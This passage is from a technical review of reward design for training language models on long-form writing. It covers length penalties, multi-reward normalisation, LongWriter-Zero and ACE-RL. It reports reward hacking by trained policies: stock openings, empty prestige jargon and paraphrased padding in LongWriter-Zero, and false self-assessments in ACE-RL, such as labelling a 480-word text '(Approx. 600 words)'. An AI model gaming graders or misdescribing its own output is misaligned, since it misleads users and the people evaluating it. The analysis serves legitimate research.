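| 2 | 2,500 words | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 1,800 words | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.585 |

At first the longer report gets the higher reward. After the first update the two reports tie, and after the second the shorter one scores higher. The third batch is under budget, so the penalty falls slightly. If the policy kept writing texts under budget, the multiplier would return to zero and the reward would depend only on quality.

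A positive multiplier stops changing when the average length equals the budget, whether or not the budget is a good one. In the earlier model of length bias, where quality peaked at 2,000 words, a budget of 2,000 words would make the multiplier settle at a penalty of 0.2 points per hundred words, which cancels the bias without anyone having to measure it. With a budget of 1,500 words, the penalty would settle at 0.4 points per hundred words, and each text would lose half a point of quality, as much as with no limit.

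### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues compared the learned multipliers with fixed weights. They tried ten fixed weightings and kept the best, and they also used ten runs to locate the thresholds. Over five repetitions, the versions with exact targets and with minimum targets both scored higher in evaluation than the fixed weights. When run for three times as long as planned, the exact-target version held up better on average than the fixed weights, although one of its three runs became unstable.

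Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The policy improved faster at first with the lower thresholds but levelled off sooner, and with the higher ones it pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful.

This is good evidence that the method can hold several rewards near chosen values, but only weak evidence that it improves writing. Half of the evaluation score measured word overlap with the original reply. The other half measured variety through the number of distinct three-word sequences, the vocabulary size and the length of the longest reply, so one-sixth of the score depended directly on length. The researchers had looked for a metric that would show over-optimisation and did not intend it to represent human preferences.

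The sample replies show that the metric does not reliably measure quality. In one conversation, a doctor offers to examine a patient with a sore throat. The minimum-target policy's reply began "What's wrong with your food?" and scored 0.67, while the fixed-weight policy's reply, a complaint that the other person is always busy, scored 0.64. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest for long-form writing, because the replies were only a sentence or two long and GPT-2 is far weaker than current models.

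### LACONIC: learned and fixed weights compared

*LACONIC* is a more recent test, on models that reason at length before answering mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a budget of 2,000 tokens. Its responses were 52% shorter than the original model's, and average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

They also compared a learned multiplier with three fixed ones, under a budget of 1,000 tokens:

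| Length multiplier | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Training with the learned multiplier gave accuracy more than five points higher than training with the largest fixed one, at roughly the same length. The comparison included only three fixed values, and one between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better than any of them. But having to search for the value is the main drawback of a fixed weight. The learned version needed no such search when Liu and colleagues varied the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and they changed no other setting.

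The average of 1,643 tokens is well over the budget of 1,000, even though the model had kept close to that budget in training. The tests included harder problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response, compared with 4,000 in training.

The penalty applies only above the budget because the standard Lagrangian penalty, which also rewards responses for staying under it, was unstable. In one run the responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%, though the model later recovered. GRPO probably contributed to this collapse. If all the responses in a group are equally good, their scores differ only by the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the multiplier $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ pushes the model towards short responses as strongly as a large one. Ties are common in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and should be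 rarer with a graded quality score.

Penalising only excess length also helps when length bias varies by prompt, which a uniform penalty handled badly. With a limit of 2,000 words, the multiplier would rise until the texts for biased prompts shrank to 2,000 words, without affecting the others. This works only if all the prompts have the same best length. If the best length for a prompt were 1,000 words, the penalty would not discourage padding until the text passed 2,000.

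The ceiling $\Lambda$ on the multiplier also keeps the penalty from growing so large that a wrong answer within the budget $B$ scores higher than a correct one that exceeds it. Liu and colleagues show that this holds if $\Lambda$ is below $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. Their argument relies on rewards of 0 and 1. If two essays have quality scores of 0.60 and 0.65, a much smaller multiplier is enough to reverse their ranking.

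*Leash* (2025), another method for reasoning models, adjusts a length penalty in the same way around a target length. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), also for reasoning models, makes brevity the objective and correctness and format the constraints. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way reached 88.7% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 76.8% for an earlier method of combining the same rewards. A designer of long-form rewards could similarly ask for the shortest report that reaches a given quality score, but training would then strongly reward short texts that the grader overrates.

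### Learned weights on open-ended text

The closest recent test on open-ended text constrains obedience to instructions instead of length. A chatbot's developer usually sets standing rules in a system prompt, which may conflict with a user's request. For example, the rules might tell the model to reply only with questions, while the user wants a plain fact. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maximises usefulness to the user, subject to a minimum average score for obeying the system prompt. Another language model scores each reply separately for usefulness and obedience.

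*HIPO* computes a separate GRPO advantage for each score before applying the multiplier, so the multiplier keeps its effect even when all replies are equally useful. In tests on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, both obedience and usefulness improved. This suggests the method can work when a language model judges the constraint, as one would for most requirements on a long text.

However, this limit, like a length limit, applies only to an average. In *HIPO*'s data, half the requests conflict with the system prompt. If the threshold were 0.8, a policy could meet it by scoring 1.0 on the easy half and only 0.6 on the conflicts, which matter most.

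In *IR$^3$*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose limiting reward hacking itself. They reconstruct a trained model's reward, split it into features and identify those with unusually high values in known examples of hacking. In one of their four repair methods, a learned multiplier keeps the contribution of these features below a set limit, typically 10–20% of its original level. This method can only control the kinds of hacking that the examples reveal, and someone still has to choose the limit.

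### Thresholds and oscillation

A limit of 2,000 words is easier to choose than a penalty of 0.13 because readers can understand it and it doesn't depend on the scale of the quality score. Sometimes the user supplies the limit. A threshold for a reward model's score is much harder to choose. Moskovitz and colleagues needed their evaluation score to locate the proxy points, and in ordinary training, getting such a score would mean repeatedly asking people to judge the texts. They also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. With three rewards, it outperformed tuned fixed weights using a third of the total training steps, but it still needed the evaluation score during training.

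Learned multipliers can also oscillate, because they respond late. In the word-limit example, the third batch was already too short, yet the penalty remained high enough to favour short texts. The texts might keep getting shorter until the multiplier had fallen, and then grow past the limit again. The usual theory guarantees only that averages over training settle, but the designer has to release the final model, which may write 1,000 or 3,000 words depending on when training stops.

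In the dialogue experiment, the swings were worst in a version that maximised both rewards while capping them, so its objective conflicted with its limits. The METEOR multiplier in the best version also swung, but had long stable periods. To reduce instability, the researchers kept the multipliers within fixed bounds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update and proves that the final policy, not just the average, converges under the paper's assumptions.

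How much the multiplier's settings matter seems to depend on the number of limits. In *LACONIC*, which uses a single length budget, Liu and colleagues changed the multiplier's step size tenfold, and accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%. *LOCU* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with several constraints, warns that results can depend heavily on the multipliers' starting values and step sizes. In its experiments, a controller designed to damp oscillation kept the policy near its limits only within a narrow range of settings. Long-form rewards usually combine several requirements, so this warning probably applies to them more than the *LACONIC* result does. This sensitivity may also help explain why designers of such rewards have often preferred simpler schemes, such as fixed equal weights or penalties sized within each group of rollouts.

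## LongWriter-Zero: equal weight for length, quality and format

LongWriter-Zero, released in June 2025, uses one of these simpler schemes. Wu, Bai and colleagues trained it with separate rewards for length, writing quality and format, each with a fixed weight of one third. They applied the weights to advantages instead of raw scores so that a reward with widely spread scores could not dominate the others.

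### A word range for each prompt

The length reward has no single target. For each prompt, another language model, QwQ-32B, predicts a suitable range of word counts, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high-school essay. If the prompt states a length, the range extends 10% either side, so a request for 3,000 words gives a range of 2,700 to 3,300. A response of $L$ words then scores:

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} L / L_{\text{lower}} & \text{if } L < L_{\text{lower}} \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le L \le L_{\text{upper}} \\ (L_{\max} - L)/(L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}) & \text{if } L > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

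For the 3,000-word request, a response of 1,350 words scores 0.5 and one of 3,000 words scores 1. The score at 6,000 words depends on the maximum length $L_{\max}$, which Wu and colleagues do not specify. If $L_{\max}$ is 12,000 words, the highest upper bound that QwQ-32B may predict, the score is 6,000/8,700, or 0.69. If $L_{\max}$ is 10,000 words, the score is 0.60.

With the 12,000-word maximum, a response to this request loses 0.037 for every hundred words below the range and only 0.011 for every hundred words above it. That seems sensible for a policy that starts out writing too little, but it means overlong responses to short requests lose little reward. For a social media post with a range of 0 to 300 words, a text of 1,500 words would score 0.90.

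The ranges also turn limits into targets. "No more than 2,000 words" becomes a range of 1,800 to 2,000, so a 1,000-word answer scores 0.56 even though it obeys the limit. "At least 2,000 words" becomes 2,000 to 2,200, so answers over 2,200 words lose marks even though the user allowed them.

Every length within the range gets a length reward of 1, so only the other rewards can separate outputs there. If the writing grader gives longer text higher scores, the policy will probably drift towards the upper end of the range. Above the range, the length reward starts to fall, which counteracts the drift.

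### The writing and format rewards

The writing score comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B. Wu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on human preferences between pieces of writing. It gives one score for overall quality, including fluency and coherence, but they acknowledge it does not cover detailed factual accuracy.

The format reward checks that a response consists of one planning section followed by one section with the finished text, and it penalises passages that overlap in meaning. Without that penalty, the policy could reach the target length by writing almost the same paragraph several times.

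### Why raw scores give unequal weight

If a designer simply adds several rewards, the one that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the GRPO advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. Adding 100 points to every length score would not change the advantage, because the spread would stay the same.

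In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was in English and scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalised each reward separately, GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting model's translations better than the original model's in 69% of comparisons, against 36% for the model trained on the sum.

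LongWriter-Zero uses the same remedy. Each reward gets its own advantage within the group, and training uses their average:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\big)$$

Wu and colleagues also describe rescaling each reward to between −1 and 1. This should make no difference if they then apply the standard advantage formula, which cancels any linear rescaling.

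Suppose the policy writes four reports in answer to the 3,000-word request, all with the same format score. The writing scores are invented:

| Report | Length reward | Writing score | Advantage from raw sum | Average of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words, weaker writing | 1.0 | 0.60 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 3,000 words, better writing | 1.0 | 0.70 | +1.18 | +0.67 |
| 1,350 words, weaker writing | 0.5 | 0.60 | −1.18 | −0.67 |
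| 1,350 words, better writing | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.78 | 0 |

With the raw sum, training reinforces both full-length reports and suppresses both short ones, and writing quality affects only the strength of the update. With separate advantages, training no longer suppresses the better-written short report, because its quality makes up for the missing words.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, analyses the same choice more generally. Its simplest example has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO on the summed rewards gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other passes both, the advantages are the same, although the difference in quality is larger. Normalising each reward before summing doubles the advantages in this second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

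They also argue that separate normalisation recovers a signal when the totals tie. In their example, two of three rollouts pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. This example appears to be wrong, because the separate advantages are non-zero but cancel when added.

Their experiments mostly support the method. They trained three models on mathematics, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, and tested each on five benchmarks. Separate normalisation gave higher accuracy than GRPO on the summed rewards in 10 of the 15 comparisons and lower accuracy in four. It also produced fewer over-length responses in all 15. The largest gain in accuracy was on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% instead of 23.1%. However, none of these tasks involved writing, and programs could check every reward exactly.

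After adding the separate advantages, *GDPO* standardises the totals across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without this step. LongWriter-Zero divides the total by three, and its description doesn't mention standardising it. When all the reports in a group have the same length score and the same format score, only the writing advantage is left, at a third of its normal strength.

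### Small differences at full strength

Ordinary GRPO already enlarges small gaps in the total reward. Separate normalisation does the same to each reward, including one whose scores barely differ.

Suppose three of four reports are within the 2,700–3,300 range and the fourth has 3,310 words. With a maximum length of 12,000 words, the fourth report's length reward is 0.999 and the others' is 1. Its length advantage is −1.73, the same as it would have been at 1,350 words. In a group of 32 with one report outside the range, that report's length advantage is −5.57. No reward can produce a larger advantage, positive or negative, in a group of that size, so the report's writing score could at most cancel it.

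The length reward stays at its maximum throughout the target range, which limits the damage because the length advantages are all zero when every report falls within that range. The writing score has no such range, so its noise still gets full weight when the reports are nearly equal in quality.

One response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* when training on writing and other open-ended tasks, and in a diagnostic run the reward rose faster and peaked higher. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a model to call software tools, the model never learned the required format, whereas a model trained with ordinary GRPO produced it 76% of the time.

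A minimum value for the denominator may be a better compromise. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) uses one, although it adds the rewards before normalising because scaling them separately changes their effective weights. With a minimum denominator of 0.05 for LongWriter-Zero's length reward, the report that was ten words too long in the group of four would have an advantage of −0.02, and the 1,350-word report would still have −1.73. *DIVA-GRPO* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, instead rescales advantages according to the range of rewards in the group.

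### Equal weight and equal influence

Even with equal weights, two rewards that favour the same texts can together outweigh a third. If the writing reward model gives longer text higher scores, those scores will be correlated with the length reward whenever the policy writes too little. If that correlation is 0.5 and the format reward is unrelated to either, the formula in *MO-GRPO* gives the length and writing rewards each a correlation of 0.75 with the final advantage, and the format reward 0.5. That would weaken the repetition penalty at the stage when the policy most needs to write more.

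A reward can also keep too much influence after the policy has nearly mastered it, as the ten-word overshoot showed. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In mathematics, this gave higher accuracy than *GDPO* in 12 of 15 comparisons, though usually with slightly more over-length responses.

Policies also tend to learn the easiest reward first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy temporarily fell. Halving the weight on length made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising one model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Length and format are probably also easier to learn than good writing,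 so equal weights may not protect quality early in training.

### Results

Wu and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5-32B on 30 billion tokens, mostly from novels and other books. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on requests from real chatbot users, with responses of up to 14,000 tokens. The table gives the results on WritingBench and Arena-Write. The last column is the WritingBench score for meeting length requirements, on prompts that have them.

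| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo | Length requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1447 | 8.5 |
| Without continued pretraining | 8.12 | 1221 | 7.4 |
| Without continued pretraining or planning | 8.04 | 668 | 7.0 |
| Supervised training on long examples | 8.08 | 964 | not listed |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 1343 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 | 8.7 |

LongWriter-Zero has the highest overall scores. Its lead over Qwen3-235B on WritingBench is only 0.01, but Qwen3-235B has about seven times as many parameters. The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 7.60 for the standard instruction-trained model of the same size.

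Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently beats supervised training, but their figures suggest that the three rewards work well mainly in a model that plans before writing, and better still in one that was also pretrained on a lot of long text. With the rewards but no planning or extra pretraining, the model had an Elo rating of 668, well below the supervised model's 964. Planning raised the rating to 1221. Continued pretraining added another 226 points, but raised the supervised model's rating by only 7.

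The length scores are also lower than one might expect from a model trained with a length reward. LongWriter-Zero scores slightly below both larger rivals, and the two versions without continued pretraining score below the 7.7 of the original 8-billion-parameter LongWriter. LongWriter-Zero did better on LongBench-Write, which marks length and quality separately, scoring 84.2 out of 100 for length against 82.6 for the best earlier LongWriter model.

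Wu and colleagues also compared responses to about 200 user requests. With GPT-4.1 as judge and ties counted as half a win, LongWriter-Zero's win rate was above 62% against each of six other models. Three human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though by smaller margins. The human judgements are the best evidence that the gains are real, because the annotators had no connection with the reward model.

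The sample texts still have faults that none of the three rewards directly measures. One prompt asks for a 400-word ghost story with clear logic. In LongWriter-Zero's story, the narrator remembers falling asleep as a child to a mother's lullabies, but a paragraph later the mother turns out to have died giving birth to the narrator.

### Missing tests of each reward

Wu and colleagues tested the effects of planning and pretraining, but did not train a version without the length, writing or format reward. They also did not compare normalising the rewards separately with simply adding them. Their evidence for the reward design is that the basic version's Elo rating rose from about 200 to over 600 during training. But that version started from a model with no instruction training, and many other rewards might have produced a similar rise.

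It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from better writing and how much from reaching a suitable length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a reward that only counted tokens did about as well as a learned reward. Length could matter here too, since the Arena-Write judge is explicitly instructed to consider whether a response is as long as the user would expect. A run with only the length and format rewards would show how well the policy can do without any judgement of quality. A run without the length reward would show whether the writing reward model's preferences lead to a reasonable length.

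Weng and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with different rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an overall quality score, a prompt-specific rubric, and programs that check exact constraints such as length:

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 100) | Exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Overall score only | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Rubric only | 57.9 | 64.7 |
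| Overall score and rubric | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| Overall score, rubric and programs | 59.3 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary reward model only | 58.7 | 56.1 |

Adding the programs clearly improved how well the model followed exact instructions, but raised the writing score by less than a point. An ordinary reward model alone did about as well on writing as the more elaborate combinations. If LongWriter-Zero's rewards work similarly, its length and format rewards may do more to meet the user's requirements than to improve the prose.

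### Three ways the policy gamed the rewards

In an appendix on limitations, Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking that they saw during training. The policy sometimes began with a stock opening such as "Early morning…", and it inserted sophisticated-sounding terms, often "quantum entanglement" or "neural manifold", where they added nothing. The writing reward model reliably gave both high scores. The policy also padded its text to the length target by repeating earlier passages in slightly different words.

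Equal weighting helps to explain why a model might learn to repeat itself. Suppose three of four reports stop at 1,350 words, and the fourth restates every paragraph to reach 2,700. The fourth report's length advantage is 1.73. If the format check misses the repetition, training will reinforce the report unless its writing score is extremely poor compared with the others. If the check catches it and the other three have equal format scores, the format advantage is −1.73. This exactly cancels the gain from length, so length and format together give no net reward or penalty for repetition, and the overall advantage depends only on the writing score.

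Wu and colleagues added penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences, checks on structure, and a multi-stage detector for repeated patterns. They report that these measures substantially reduced the most common hacks, though they give no figures, and that some reworded repetition still got through. A stricter detector might catch more of it, but could also penalise a report for returning to its main argument in the conclusion.

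The countermeasures do little about stock openings and prestige vocabulary. A stock opening appears only once in each text, so checking a text for repetition cannot find it. A designer would have to compare texts written for different prompts or retrain the writing reward model, which is the source of both habits. These habits could also have raised the benchmark scores, since Wu and colleagues warn that WritingBench's small critic model may be vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences.

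## ACE-RL: a separate list of constraints for every instruction

LongWriter-Zero's stock openings and prestige vocabulary came from its writing reward model. In ACE-RL, released in September 2025, Chen and colleagues replace such a model with a checklist for each instruction. A large language model reads the instruction and writes questions about what a good response should contain, and a smaller model checks every rollout against them.

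ACE-RL's motivating example is a request for a 3,000-word story about a struggling young couple, with an ironic, O. Henry-style twist at the end. Most good stories have no such twist, so a reward model would learn very little from general preference data about whether a story gives this user what they wanted.

### From a request to a list of questions

The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-235B selected the 32,000 requests likely to need more than 2,000 words, then wrote a rubric for each one, usually with two to eight questions and an average of 5.48. The questions cover explicit constraints, which the user stated, and implicit constraints, which the user didn't mention but would probably expect. Both kinds count equally in the reward, even though the implicit ones are the model's guesses.

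One user wanted a design for a home storage server and listed the available disks. The two smallest were for booting the system, and two slow ones were for backups. The user preferred mirrored disks to RAIDZ, which takes longer to rebuild after a failure. The rubric's eight questions include whether the design mirrors the two smallest disks, gives the slow disks their own pool and leaves room for expansion, and whether the response explains its choices.

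These questions are far more specific than "is the response helpful?", but they have gaps. The user listed 18 disks but only 17 drive bays, and no question covers whether the disks fit. The user also invited a short questionnaire if the model needed more information, but the rubric gives no credit for one. Some points count roughly twice. For example, putting the slow disks in a separate pool satisfies the question about backups and most of the one about keeping slow disks away from the main storage.

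In a second example, a user describes an imaginary theocracy and tells the model not to write a story yet. None of the five questions covers that instruction, so a story that touched on all five themes could get full marks.

Qwen3-235B also predicts an acceptable length range, up to 10,000 words, from the instruction and rubric. The reward formula uses a single target length, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how they get it from the range.

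### The reward

The verifier, Qwen3-8B, writes a short analysis that refers to passages in the response before it gives each mark of 1, 0.5 or 0. With $N$ constraints and marks $s_i$, the constraint reward is:

$$R_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The length reward depends on $\delta$, the relative gap between the response's length $L$ and the target $L_t$:

$$\delta = \frac{|L - L_t|}{L_t}, \qquad R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \le 0.2 \\ e^{-0.5(\delta - 0.2)} & \text{if } \delta > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

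Here 0.2 is the tolerance and 0.5 the decay factor. The overall reward is the plain average of the two:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_L + R_C)$$

Unlike in LongWriter-Zero, GRPO normalises only this total, so the formula fixes the weight of length relative to the constraints. We can therefore calculate what change in word count affects the reward as much as one constraint.

### How many words a constraint is worth

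Suppose the O. Henry story has a target of 3,000 words and a rubric of five constraints. Fully meeting a constraint that was previously unmet raises $R_C$ by 0.2 and the total by 0.10. Partly meeting it adds 0.05. The cost of missing the target length is as follows:

| Length of story | Length reward | Loss in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0.70 | 0.148 |
| 1,500 words | 0.86 | 0.070 |
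| 2,400 to 3,600 words | 1 | 0 |
| 4,500 words | 0.86 | 0.070 |
| 6,000 words | 0.67 | 0.165 |
| 9,000 words | 0.41 | 0.297 |

Writing twice as much as the user asked for therefore raises the reward if it helps the story meet two more constraints. A 6,000-word story that meets all five scores 0.835, while a 3,000-word story that meets three scores 0.80. In a group of only these two, GRPO would reinforce the longer story and suppress the one of the right length. Meeting just one more constraint offsets an overrun of up to 65%, which is a total length of about 4,900 words.

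These figures depend on the number of questions, because each constraint adds $1/(2N)$ to the reward. With eight questions, meeting one more constraint offsets the penalty for an overrun of up to 47%, and with two questions, up to 159%. How far the policy can overrun and still gain reward may therefore depend on how finely Qwen3-235B happened to divide the request.

Short texts lose little reward. A text can't fall short of the target by more than 100%, so even an empty response has a length reward of 0.67. A 300-word outline that met all five constraints would score 0.85, more than a full-length story that missed two of them. LongWriter-Zero's length reward for the same outline would be about 0.11. ACE-RL relies mostly on the verifier to keep texts from being too short, by withholding full marks for points that a response mentions but doesn't develop.

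Exceeding the requested length is probably worthwhile in some cases. Many readers would accept 4,500 words if the story had the ending they asked for, though an editor with a fixed page might not. But whether a constraint counts as met depends on the verifier, and a longer text contains more that a lenient verifier could wrongly credit. Any such errors matter more during training, because the policy can be rewarded for exploiting them.

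Training also capped each response at 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. This limited overruns on a 3,000-word request but made targets near 10,000 words unreachable.

### Results against supervised training and a holistic judge

Chen and colleagues trained five small models and compared ACE-RL with supervised training on LongWriter's examples and with reinforcement learning using a holistic judge. The holistic judge is the same Qwen3-8B, which rates each response as a whole on general qualities such as relevance and coherence. The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100, with Arena-Write win rates in brackets.

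| Policy | Before | Supervised | Holistic judge | ACE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 (3%) | 51.25 (18%) | 61.25 (30%) | 75.68 (48%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.07 (8%) | 56.31 (30%) | 70.34 (44%) | 77.52 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.04 (16%) | 62.11 (42%) | 70.28 (44%) | 78.57 (58%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 69.30 (36%) | – | 76.07 (55%) | 79.88 (58%) |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.43 (39%) | – | 79.65 (60%) | 82.56 (68%) |

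ACE-RL has the highest score in every row on both benchmarks. Its lead over the holistic judge on WritingBench shrinks from 14 points for the weakest starting model to 3 for the strongest, so the method may add less to models that already write well. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report average improvements of 20.70% over supervised training and 7.32% over the judge, but these are differences in points, averaged over three and five models respectively. The relative improvements are about 37% and 11%.

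ACE-RL improved Qwen3-1.7B slightly more with thinking (reasoning before writing) switched off, from 64.42 to 76.94, than with it on. In LongWriter-Zero, by contrast, the rewards worked poorly without a planning stage. One likely reason for the difference is that ACE-RL starts from models that can already follow instructions, while LongWriter-Zero started from a base model.

Human annotators also compared responses to Arena-Write prompts and preferred the ACE-RL version of Qwen3-4B to both the original model and the version trained with the holistic judge. This is useful support because neither benchmark is independent of the method. WritingBench's criteria for each prompt are very close to what ACE-RL trains on, and the Arena-Write judge, Qwen3-235B, also wrote the rubrics. However, the description of the human test omits the number of annotators and how often they agreed.

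### What else differed from the judge baseline

Chen and colleagues credit the gain over the holistic judge to the constraints, but the two methods differ in other ways. It's unclear whether the judge baseline had a length reward. If it didn't, ACE-RL should have gained most on WritingBench's length requirements, but for most models it didn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over the baseline was 8.1 points on those requirements and 8.3 overall. Only Qwen3-4B gained clearly more on length, with a lead of 4.7 points compared with 2.9 overall. Either the baseline also had a length reward, or the length reward made little difference to these scores.

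The verifier and the judge were both Qwen3-8B, but the verifier also had questions written by a model about thirty times larger. Working out what a good storage design needs is arguably harder than checking whether a given design has it, and in ACE-RL the large model did the harder part in advance. This is a sensible use of a large model, since it writes each rubric once and the small model does all the repeated checking. But because only the verifier had the larger model's help, the experiment can't separate the value of a rubric from the value of a better-informed grader.

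The same applies to the self-reward test, in which Qwen3-4B checked its own rollouts. It scored 81.76 on WritingBench, compared with 82.56 when the 8-billion-parameter verifier checked them and 79.65 when the larger model acted as a holistic judge. Chen and colleagues suggest that models could improve themselves this way without larger judges, but the rubrics and target lengths in this test still came from Qwen3-235B.

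The verifier's size mattered more for the weakest policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 71.30 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 75.68 with the usual one. The same change in size improved its score with the holistic judge by only 1.7 points, from 59.57 to 61.25. The policy scored ten points higher with the smaller verifier than with the larger judge.

Chen and colleagues also point out that ACE-RL's rewards varied more within a group than the holistic judge's scores, which clustered in a narrow range. They take this as a sign that constraints separate good responses from bad ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation anyway and noise also creates spread. Five marks chosen at random from 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, would give the constraint reward a standard deviation of about 0.18. The wider range probably does reduce the kind of ties that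 Huang and colleagues found, since $R_C$ has 11 possible values with five constraints.

In Weng and colleagues' experiment, a rubric also beat an overall score, but an ordinary reward model did slightly better than the rubric. Chen and colleagues trained none of their five models against an ordinary reward model.

### Untested weights and reassuring notes

None of the ACE-RL experiments varies the equal weights, the tolerance or the decay factor, and none removes the length reward. The trade-off between length and constraints therefore depends on settings that nobody seems to have tuned, at least in the published results. The experiments also don't test for over-optimisation. At 64 instructions per step, the 200 training steps would use at most 12,800 of the 32,000 instructions, so the policy probably saw each rubric no more than once. That makes it hard to exploit the gaps in any particular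 rubric, but the policy could still exploit the verifier's general weaknesses, which are the same for every prompt.

A few of the sample responses include claims about themselves that could affect a verifier's judgment. The trained Qwen3-4B was asked for a company profile of about 600 words. It wrote around 480, the bottom of the tolerated range, and added "(Approx. 600 words)" at the end. When asked for a mystery plot with an emphasis on logical consistency, it appended a section claiming that the plot was consistent and its finances realistic, though in the plot a company rumoured to be near bankruptcy escapes a merger by paying its rival a $20 million loan. The trained Qwen2.5-7B ended its response to the same prompt with a similar claim.

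The note about length can't raise the length reward, which depends on the actual word count. An assurance of consistency could raise the constraint reward, because the verifier is a language model that looks for passages showing the constraint is met. Chat models wrote notes like these long before ACE-RL, so the samples don't prove that the reward encouraged them. Counting the notes before and after training would help show whether it did.

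### Writing-RL: references that get harder

Chen and colleagues adapted the holistic judge's prompt from *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which the judge compares two texts. They removed the comparison because ACE-RL uses no reference texts. The idea behind comparing is that a judge may be able to pick the better of two essays even when it has trouble choosing between a 7 and an 8 for a single essay.

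Lei and colleagues started with models already fine-tuned for writing. For each instruction, they collected responses from the policy and from four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A critic model scored the responses. They kept the instructions with the widest gap between the policy's score and the best score from a stronger model, expecting the policy to learn the most from these. They discarded instructions on which all four stronger models scored poorly.

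In training, the judge, Qwen-Plus, first compares the policy's text with the lowest-scoring reference for an instruction. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the judge uses the reference with the next-higher score when that instruction comes up again. The criteria stay the same throughout. Since judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second. This makes winning slightly harder and avoids having to run each comparison in both orders.

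They tested the parts of this design separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. The first set of tests used fixed references:

| Reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Judge scores each text alone | 84.50 |
| Comparison with the policy's own earlier response | 86.80 |
| Comparison with Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Comparison with DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Comparison with the best available response | 82.51 |

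Comparing responses raised the score by about three points, while scoring them separately raised it by less than one. But comparing against the best response from the start of training left the model worse than no reinforcement learning at all. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of wins early in training, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If a policy beat its reference 2% of the time, a group of 32 rollouts would have about a 52% chance of containing no win, and under GRPO the policy would learn nothing from such a group unless there were ties. Lei and colleagues mainly used PPO, which can still learn from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, but it would learn little about good writing.

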